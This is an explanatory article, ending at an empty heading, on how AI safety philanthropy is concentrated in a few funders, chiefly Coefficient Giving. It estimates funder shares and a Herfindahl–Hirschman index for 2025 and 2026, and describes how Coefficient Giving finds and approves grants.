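# Concentration of AI safety grantmaking in a few organisations

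## What AI safety grantmaking is and how it began

AI safety grantmaking is the giving of philanthropic money to research, policy work and training that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harm might come from a system that escapes human control, or from people who use AI to design a new pathogen. Funders define the field differently, and some include the welfare of AI systems or AI's effects on the economy. Most of the money passes through a few organisations. Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest. Others include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. A fairly small number of people therefore decide which projects get money, and people in the field argue about how these decision-makers find applicants and whom they overlook.

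### Why so much of the work depends on gifts

AI companies also employ safety researchers, and governments fund some research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, roughly estimates from team sizes and salaries that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together cost about $32 million a year. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that came from Coefficient Giving. According to the survey, it is fairly certain that most of the academic safety groups it lists relied on philanthropic grants.

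A group that tests an AI company's models, or lobbies for laws to bind the company, has a conflict of interest if that company pays its staff. Some funders turn down company money for this reason. The Astralis Foundation, which works from the UK and Sweden, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Another argument for philanthropic funding is economic, and Coefficient Giving (2025) set it out in an essay by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. A company that makes its AI more capable is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne largely by other people, so competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety. Governments have a milder version of the same problem, because even a large country captures only part of the worldwide benefit of the research it pays for. This is a good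 explanation of why safety work would be short of money, but it doesn't establish that philanthropy is the right remedy, since a tax or a legal duty on the companies could also fund the work. Coefficient Giving is also a philanthropic organisation, so it has an interest in the argument.

In the meantime, many groups have to ask donors for money. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* to expand until June 2027, or $2.4 million to cover only its baseline budget. Two of the field's main advisers, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, had evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors.

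### Donors, advisers, grantmakers, pooled funds and regrantors

A donor owns the money, and a grantmaker investigates projects and decides, or recommends, where it goes. Some donors do both jobs, but someone giving away several billion dollars usually can't review the applications personally.

Advisers help donors choose grants but leave the final decision to them. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for rich donors and recommends grants to them. Coefficient Giving offers a similar service, described in its *Custom grant portfolios*. Donors receive vetted recommendations every month, quarter or year, and either pay the grantees themselves or have Coefficient Giving's staff handle the contracts and payments.

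In a pooled fund, many donors put money into one pot and leave the choice of grants to the people who run it. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* advertised such a fund to the public, though Longview is now closing the fund. Longview also runs private funds for people who give more than $100,000. Only the donors see those funds' reports, which makes it easier to back confidential or long-shot projects. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* gives the usual argument for pooling, which is that the field moves quickly and its results are hard to measure, so ordinary donors do better to rely on specialists.

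A regrantor is an individual who gets a budget of other people's money and decides how to grant it without a committee. Manifund, an online funding platform, has run a regranting programme since 2023. Its *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors, who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In August 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to a new research group called Timaeus. The group grew and later merged with Resolution, a nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million in July 2026. Manifund hand-picked this success for *Regranting in 2026*, which it wrote to raise money, but the example illustrates a common sequence in which individuals with small budgets fund a group before the largest funder does.

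In practice these roles overlap. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the best-known pooled fund in the field, got about half of its 2022 money from direct donations and about 40% from Coefficient Giving, according to the *Overview*. A grantee with one grant from each would appear to have two funders, even though much of the money came from Coefficient Giving.

### From a donor's account to a salary

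Suppose a software engineer wants to leave a job and work full-time on AI safety. The money to support this could come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They have moved much of their fortune into a private foundation, Good Ventures, and into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity. The donor cannot take the money back but keeps the right to advise where it goes.

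Staff at Coefficient Giving investigate a possible grantee and write a recommendation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, a separate entity awards each grant, rather than the company that employs the staff. That entity might be Good Ventures, a donor-advised fund or one of Coefficient Giving's own charities. The legal checks that follow mostly involve looking up an American charity in the tax authority's database, but they commonly take 45 to 90 days for a foreign nonprofit. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the money goes to a bank account in the grantee's legal name.

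In 2025 BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started in 2022, received $25.6 million over three years in this way. BlueDot in turn gives individuals career transition grants, which generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000. The application takes about 45 minutes and a decision about 12 days. If BlueDot's staff approve the engineer's application, the grant replaces the old salary. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 95 such grants, worth $5.65 million, by Manifund's count. BlueDot has raised $71 million in all, so nobody can trace a particular salary to a particular donor. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its own programme for career changers and sent those applicants to BlueDot, along with a grant to support the work.

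Several institutions handle the money on this route, but only the staff who recommended BlueDot and the BlueDot staff who picked the engineer effectively decide who receives it. Coefficient Giving says in its public answers to grantees' questions that the paying entities have approved over 99% of its recommendations. It also advises grantees to spend little time on the reports that one of those entities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, requires for its own compliance. Coefficient Giving typically never sees these reports, and the foundation makes grants in this area only at Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Who recommended a grant is therefore a better guide to who decided on it than the name on the payment.

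### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Tuna and Moskovitz launched Good Ventures in 2011 but chose not to build a large grantmaking staff inside it. Instead, they partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to look for neglected giving opportunities. The project took its own name in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still holds the wealth, about $10 billion as of November 2025 according to the Observer, while the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, does the research and recommends the grants.

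These bodies are formally separate, but the donors are close to the decisions. Coefficient Giving's two main boards have four members each. Tuna chairs both, and Moskovitz sits on both. Forbes India reported that Tuna and Berger also take a weekly walk to discuss strategy and the pace of spending. For most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

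Coefficient Giving changed its name partly because people confused the old one with those of better-known organisations, and partly because "open" no longer fit as well. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they stopped as the organisation grew. It also made a more substantial change, turning each internal programme into a fund that outside donors can join. It invited anyone who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch.

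In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of the total of just over $1 billion and more than twice the 2024 figure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) put outside giving over the previous two years at more than $300 million, mostly for global health. Opening to other donors therefore seems to have brought little new money to AI safety at first.

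### How the funders appeared

The first formal call for proposals in AI safety came in 2015. That January the Future of Life Institute, then an all-volunteer group in Boston, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and afterwards Elon Musk pledged it $10 million for research. The call drew nearly 300 applicants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million.

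Part of that sum was Coefficient Giving's first AI safety grant. Its programme officer Howie Lempel had read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that they found more good proposals than Musk's $6 million for the round would cover, so Coefficient Giving added $1,186,000. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), its staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding before it added its money. They were also surprised that many projects ran on around $60,000 a year, less than they would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

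The whole field was tiny then. The *Overview* collects old estimates of about $9 million for 2017, about $40 million for 2019 (counting only money from effective altruists) and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. These estimates use different definitions of the field, so they don't show a reliable trend, but they do show its rough size. Coefficient Giving alone now gives several times the largest of these amounts each year.

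The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Coefficient Giving. The two were linked by staff as well as money. At one point the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund had both taken jobs at Coefficient Giving, and EA Funds, which houses the funds, announced that they would step down as chairs to make the organisations more separate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Before that, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) had handled much of Tallinn's giving.

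Since 2022, new funders have entered the field almost every year. Most of the entries below are based on Manifund's bulletin, but the details of the AI Safety Fund come from the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

| Start | Funder | Where the money comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Made grants for a few months, until FTX went bankrupt |
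| 2023 | Manifund | Donors who use the platform | Hosts public proposals and regrantors |
| 2023 | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | Pools money for urgent gaps |
| 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two older foundations | Supports independent research; now appears to be winding down |
| 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Plans grants for "AI resilience", among other programmes |
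| 2026 | Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Part-time evaluators advise several funders at once |
| 2026 | Transformative AI Fund | A seed grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, plus donations | Makes early-stage grants |
| 2026 | GTR AI Safety Fund | The German technology investor Jan Beckers | Backs individuals and young organisations |

Tallinn and Moskovitz each appear more than once among the field's donors, so a new organisation does not always mean a new donor. In 2026, Moskovitz also joined Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers had decided to step back. *Closing the LTFF* explains that they thought it right to close the fund because donors had trusted them personally. EA Funds launched the successor, betting that much more philanthropic money would soon arrive and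 that too few organisations were ready to use it.

### Where the wealth comes from

Two of the field's longest-standing large donors made their fortunes in software, Moskovitz at Facebook and Tallinn at Skype. Several sudden gifts came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave $4 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million. The Future of Life Institute received a far larger cryptocurrency gift the same year.

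The newest source of funding is wealth from AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes India put the stake at an estimated $500 million in November 2025. By then the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly, Tuna said, to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged share was worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in late 2026, according to Associated Press figures in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody has said how much of it will go to AI safety. Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies would then be paying for work meant to keep those companies in check, which is uncomfortable even if all of them mean well.

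### The link to effective altruism

Many of these donors and grantmakers also come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label", but Coefficient Giving has long been a major supporter of the movement's organisations and events, and its test for choosing causes (how important, how neglected, how tractable) is widely used in the movement. Anthropic's founders also have ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, and that the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

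Grantmakers and applicants had personal ties from the first AI safety grant, before there was much money to give. In 2015 Coefficient Giving's staff published a list of their connections to applicants to the Future of Life Institute. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Another analyst, who took part in decisions on the grant, was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had also submitted two proposals. Such overlap was probably hard to avoid when so few people worked on the subject, and the staff deserve credit for disclosing it.

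Some AI philanthropy comes from outside this circle. The Independent's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* reports that in October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mellon, committed $500 million over five years to a coalition called Humanity AI. Its priorities are democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Most counts of AI safety funding exclude such grants because they mostly address harms other than the catastrophic ones that worry Moskovitz and Tallinn. One member of the coalition, the Packard Foundation, also backs the AI Safety Fund.

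## How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money that the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025, and it will probably supply a little over half in 2026. These shares are based on estimates of each funder's giving in Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. The 2025 estimates rely largely on published grants. The 2026 estimates rely on targets, job advertisements and public remarks, and in a few cases Manifund extrapolated a full-year total from part of the year.

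Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | Expected 2026 ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
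| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | 10 | 0.5% |
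| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (before August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **566.2** | | **1,852** | |
| Future of Life Institute (not in Manifund's table) | at least 7.1 | | – | |

A dash means that Manifund gives no estimate. Manifund mentions the Future of Life Institute only in a list of funders it left out, with eight grants for 2025 worth $7.08 million. The largest, $2.3 million, went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The true figure is higher, because the Future of Life Institute's *2025 grants* covers only some of its institutional grants, and grants from its requests for proposals are on other pages. Even so, $7 million is a small sum for an organisation that received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

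### The index, step by step

One funder's 72% share doesn't show whether the other 28% comes from one rival or from fifty small ones. Economists who study competition use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to reflect both the largest share and how the rest is divided. They square each funder's percentage share and add up the squares. A field with a single funder scores 10,000, and a field with a hundred equal funders scores 100.

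The index, which sums the squares of the funders' percentage shares, is about 5,400 for 2025 and roughly 3,300 for 2026. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's share is 72.2% (409 divided by 566.2), which contributes about 5,218. Longview adds 112, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 38, Macroscopic 28, and the four smallest funders 11 between them. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's 54.0% share contributes 2,916, the OpenAI Foundation's 182, Longview's 117, and Macroscopic's and Astralis's 29 each. The remaining eight funders add about 25 between them.

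Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the previous guidelines, from 2010. AI safety funding is above both thresholds in both years. The comparison is loose, since the authorities worry about companies that can raise prices, and grantmakers don't sell anything. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

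Squaring the shares also makes the largest funder dominate the result. In 2025 Coefficient Giving accounts for 5,218 of the 5,400 points, so disputes about the index are nearly always about Coefficient Giving's share.

Grants are less concentrated by number than by value. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made 232 grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 88, Schmidt Sciences 27 and the Long-Term Future Fund 20, while 144 projects received money through Manifund. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 45% of this total, but its real share must be lower because the total excludes Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which have no available counts. Its average grant was about $1.8 million, compared with roughly $40,000 per project on Manifund. BlueDot has made more than 1,200 grants in 2026, averaging around $7,000. Someone who needs a few thousand dollars to start a project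 therefore has more funders to approach than someone who wants to build a laboratory, although BlueDot depends partly on Coefficient Giving's money.

### Which figures could change the answer

Coefficient Giving's share falls by 18 percentage points between the two years because the other funders' combined giving grows faster, from $157 million to $852 million. Coefficient Giving's own giving rises by about $590 million, and its lead over the second-largest funder grows from $349 million to $750 million.

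Several of the numbers behind that fall are shaky. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to Manifund's figures | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| **2025, no change** | 72% | 5,400 |
| Add the Future of Life Institute's $7.1m | 71% | 5,300 |
| Use Coefficient Giving's own total of $351m | 69% | 5,000 |
| **2026, no change** | 54% | 3,300 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives only $130m | 58% | 3,600 |
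| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 62% | 4,200 |
| Longview gives $350m | 50% | 3,000 |
| Leave out Astralis and GTR, which have no 2025 figure | 57% | 3,700 |
| Remove money that probably appears twice | 55% | 3,400 |
| Spread two large multi-year grants over their terms | 52% | 3,100 |
| Add $100m a year from Humanity AI | 51% | 3,000 |

The OpenAI Foundation contributes most to the fall, which would be about 10 points instead of 18 without it. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of those grants. The $250 million figure is Manifund's guess at the year-end total.

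The figure for Longview fell from about $350 million in the summer of 2026 to $200 million in the November edition. The first was Manifund's projection, made by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on Longview's website. The second is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Astralis and GTR have no figures for the years before 2026, although both were already giving money. Astralis raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some of the apparent growth in 2026 is therefore funding that already existed but had no yearly figure.

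Double counting makes little difference. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund ($1.75 million in 2025), so that money appears in two rows. BlueDot regrants money that came partly from Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Astralis and Macroscopic are jointly running the roughly $10 million call for projects in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), and each might count that money as its own. Even if all these overlaps are real, they total about $26 million out of $1.85 billion. In an earlier count, the *Overview*'s compiler subtracted Coefficient Giving's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice.

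Timing makes a bigger difference, because Coefficient Giving reports what it commits in a year, and a large commitment may take several years to spend. It recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If those two grants were spread evenly over their terms, Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure would be about $80 million lower. Other funders make multi-year grants too, so correcting for all of them might change the share less than the table suggests.

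Public records also leave out some grants. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's online database showed $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts as AI safety. It omitted the $160 million for Resolution, the Redwood grant, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Staff also redate and reclassify entries, and over two weeks in September the 2025 total for one of the funds fell from $97 million to $85 million. Anyone who relied on the database alone would badly underestimate how much the largest funder gives. Smaller funders can disclose even less. Astralis publishes no totals on its site, and Manifund can itemise only 9% of what it believes the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given.

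None of these changes brings the 2026 index close to 1,800. Even if every other funder were tiny, Coefficient Giving's share would have to fall to about 40% for the index to get that low.

### Whose fortune it is

Manifund's table lists organisations, and counting by donor gives a different result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Tallinn as the only funder of the 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million. In 2026 the main round nearly doubled to $63.13 million. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million of that, about the same as the year before. Moskovitz, who already provided most of the field's funding, supplied the other $29.03 million, which accounts for the fund's whole increase.

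Moskovitz also pays into Lightcone Commons. Its launch announcement in July 2026 put the contribution at about $5 million for the first round, alongside $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it. The announced amounts totalled roughly $24 million. The round has since grown to an expected $45 million, and Lightcone Commons no longer publishes most donors' contributions, so Moskovitz may have given more.

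Adding $29 million and $5 million to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion gives $1,034 million, or 56% of the 2026 total. If Moskovitz also supplied all the unexplained money at Lightcone Commons, the share would be 57%. The index by donor is about 3,500 if each of the other pooled funds counts as one donor, and closer to 3,300 if their money comes from many small donors. The latter may be partly true of Astralis, which has more than a dozen donors and says none dominates.

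If all of Coefficient Giving's AI money is counted as Moskovitz and Tuna's, their share of the field is 72% for 2025 and 56% for 2026. These figures may be too high, because outside donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025. If those donors paid for AI safety in the same proportion, the couple's share would be about 58% and 45%. Their real share is probably closer to the higher figures, because most of the outside money has gone to global health.

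The two counts measure different things. Moskovitz's $29 million went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own evaluators, so other people had a say in choosing the grants. But if Moskovitz and Tuna lost their money or changed their minds about AI, both funders would have less to grant at the same time.

Moskovitz and Tallinn also differ much more in wealth than in current giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, on top of the roughly $10 billion already in Good Ventures. The *Overview* estimates Tallinn's wealth at about $900 million. Moskovitz and his wife gave away more than $600 million across all causes in fiscal 2025 and could give much faster for years.

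Even separate fortunes may rise and fall together. In November 2026 Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, raised the possibility of a crash in AI company valuations and suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, estimated at $500 million, was a small part of his roughly $21 billion fortune in late 2025. The rest could still be exposed, because much of it comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is spending enormous sums on AI. The link to AI is clearer for other funders. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and the EA Forum's page on Macroscopic lists Anthropic's first two major funding rounds among its past investments. The Next Web points out that the money now arriving from AI companies' founders, employees and corporate budgets also depends on a handful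 of firms. In a field with thirteen funders, a bad year for those firms could hurt many of the funders at once.

### Coefficient Giving's own totals and its critics' totals

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *Overview* puts Coefficient Giving's total AI safety grants from 2017 until the start of 2025 at about $336 million.

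Its $351 million for 2025 is lower than Manifund's $409 million because the two totals cover different grants. Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for several catastrophic risks ($85 million), and the second may include work that has little to do with AI. But the database is probably missing some grants, because $351 million is more than it shows for the entire AI fund. The 2026 figure is less uncertain. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics, but Coefficient Giving counts its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far this year.

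Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a persistent critic of what she regards as an "AI doom" movement, found that a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. By October 2026 her total had reached $2.879 billion, of which she attributed 71%, about $2.04 billion, to Coefficient Giving.

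That figure is believable, since Coefficient Giving's own numbers for 2024, 2025 and 2026 alone add up to about $1.5 billion. Weiss-Blatt's overall total is smaller than the $3.5 billion in Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety funding, which covers more than 800 funders and grants going back to 2007. $2.04 billion would be 58% of Trace's total. So a critic's count and a supporter's count agree fairly well. They don't settle Sacks's argument, because people can distrust AI without being paid to, and donation totals don't show how much of the distrust was paid for.

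Some critics are much less careful about what they count. A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claimed that the donor network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's account of that report deceptive. By late 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion to all causes, with the largest share going to global health, so $5.9 billion can hardly be a figure for AI. The report put the combined amount for political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million.

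A wider definition can also make the field look less concentrated. Humanity AI's pledge would add about $100 million a year, some of it in pooled grants like those in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The McGovern Foundation made 149 AI grants in 13 countries in 2025, and Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* cites farming advice for smallholders as one example. Counting enough grants like these would bring Coefficient Giving's share below half. But a researcher who wants to test whether a model deceives its users can't apply for money meant for smallholder farmers, and would still depend on Coefficient Giving just as much.

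General foundations sometimes fund AI safety in the narrow sense. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 over two years for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. Grants of that size are too small to noticeably change any of the totals.

### Company, government and university money

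Philanthropy is only part of what the world spends on AI safety. The *Overview* reports that Coefficient Giving gave about $46 million in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million. Coefficient Giving's share of that total was 57%, which suggests that its 72% share in 2025 was unusually high, though the two counts don't cover the same funders.

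The *Overview* estimates $32 million for four companies' safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For universities, it estimates about $1 million in a normal year and $11 million in 2023, because of the National Science Foundation's programme. The university estimate is very uncertain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million depending on how much loosely related research is counted. Adding the central figures for companies and universities lowers Coefficient Giving's 2023 share from 57% to 37%. The British government also announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in 2023. Including all of it in one year would push the share below a fifth, but that counts too much, because the taskforce worked on regulation and international coordination as well as research.

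Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety spending in 2026 would fall to a third if companies, governments and universities together spent about $1.15 billion. That would pay for about 1,900 researchers at $600,000 each, the *Overview*'s 2023 cost per person for OpenAI and Anthropic. The four companies had between 25 and 95 safety staff in the same estimates. Their teams have very likely grown since, and computing now costs far more, so $1.15 billion may be possible.

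Some of the newer funding is hard to classify. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but nobody has published how much each contributed. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service.

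Much of this money is unavailable to independent groups, though. An AI company's research budget pays its own employees. AI Forge, a programme run by two American government agencies, accepts applications only from US universities, and a $5 million fund from the AI training company Mercor is open only to institutions in the US and UK. Credits and donated computing power can run experiments but can't pay a salary. Independent groups still depend mostly on the funders in Manifund's table, where Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money expected in 2026.

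## How Coefficient Giving finds and approves grants

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grantees themselves. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *How to apply for funding* said that staff expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a guide from spring 2026, describes much the same approach, with an occasional open call. Because one organisation holds so much of the field's money, it matters a good deal whom its staff know or come across.

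### Where a proposal comes from

An AI safety grant can start with a public call, a grantee that wants more money, or a project the staff think up before anyone has offered to run it.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance (laws, company policies and ways of enforcing them) is an example of the public route. It asked for an expression of interest that should take no more than an hour to write. Staff aimed to reply within three weeks, usually without feedback. Applicants who got through then spent two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether a member of staff would investigate it. People from any country could apply, but staff preferred researchers with a track record who worked at an established institution. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and anyone who needed less was supposed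 to try other funders first. With the applicant's permission, staff could also show a proposal to more than 20 other donors, but the same staff decided which proposals to recommend.

Renewals are simpler because the grantee contacts the investigator who handled the last grant and already knows the team. Staff now use renewals to push their best grantees to grow by asking what they would do with a larger budget for computing or salaries.

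The third route is active grantmaking. Staff work out what kind of organisation is missing, look for a suitable founder, and try to persuade that person to take the money, adjusting the project to the founder's strengths and views. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team, explained this approach in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). His examples of missing projects include policy advice in countries that the field has neglected, software to stop thieves from copying an AI model, and technology for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty.

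Helping to start a new organisation takes more staff time per dollar than the other two routes. An established laboratory asking for a renewal has a team, past results and a budget, so the investigator mostly has to judge whether to fund more of the same. When the organisation doesn't exist, somebody at Coefficient Giving has to study the subject for long enough to see what is missing. The likely founders already have jobs, and several may say no before one agrees. That founder may then need help with the first hires and the strategy. This work can end without a grant, and a new group can rarely spend as much in its first year as an established one. Muehlhauser doesn't quantify the difference, so it is hard to say how many renewals the staff give up for each new organisation.

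Coefficient Giving closed its public call for governance proposals on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. Muehlhauser (lukeprog on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the team would rather have had enough people to do both. The call was poorly suited to filling the gaps on Muehlhauser's list anyway, because it discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. But a public call can turn up ideas that nobody on the staff has had, and active grantmaking depends much more on the staff being right about what the field lacks.

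People can still apply publicly for some grants. In November 2026, Manifund listed two open calls at Coefficient Giving, both mainly for field-building work such as training and events, with decisions within three months. Project Tailwind, a call for founders, opened in September.

### From first conversation to payment

Once a staff member takes an interest in a group, the standard process is as follows. The times come from the spring 2026 guide, and later changes have probably shortened some of them.

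| Step | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation and short write-up | The investigator, then a manager or another senior colleague | Not stated |
| Investigation | The investigator | 1–3 months; 4–6 months for complex or multi-year grants |
| Conditional approval | The investigator's manager and senior leadership | 1–2 weeks |
| Legal checks and payment | The entity that pays | Median in 2024: 22 days for US nonprofits and for individuals, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 50 for US universities, 76 for foreign universities |

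The short write-up comes early so that a group doesn't spend weeks supplying details for a grant that senior staff would never approve. Staff often skip this step if the group has already applied through an open call, or if a renewal is about the same size as the last grant. During the investigation, staff ask what the group would do with different amounts of money and what might go wrong. The investigation takes about 20 hours of the group's time. Open Philanthropy's equivalent guide from early 2025 listed 2 to 10 hours, so the process seems to have become more demanding before it became faster.

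Some senior programme staff have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which they can recommend without the standard approval from senior leaders. The early 2025 guide also allowed investigations of a week or less when a grant was small or urgent, or when staff knew the organisation well.

After the money arrives, the investigator typically checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports. If a group wants another grant when the first one ends, the staff investigate again, this time focusing more on what the group has done with the money.

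### Faster and larger grants in 2026

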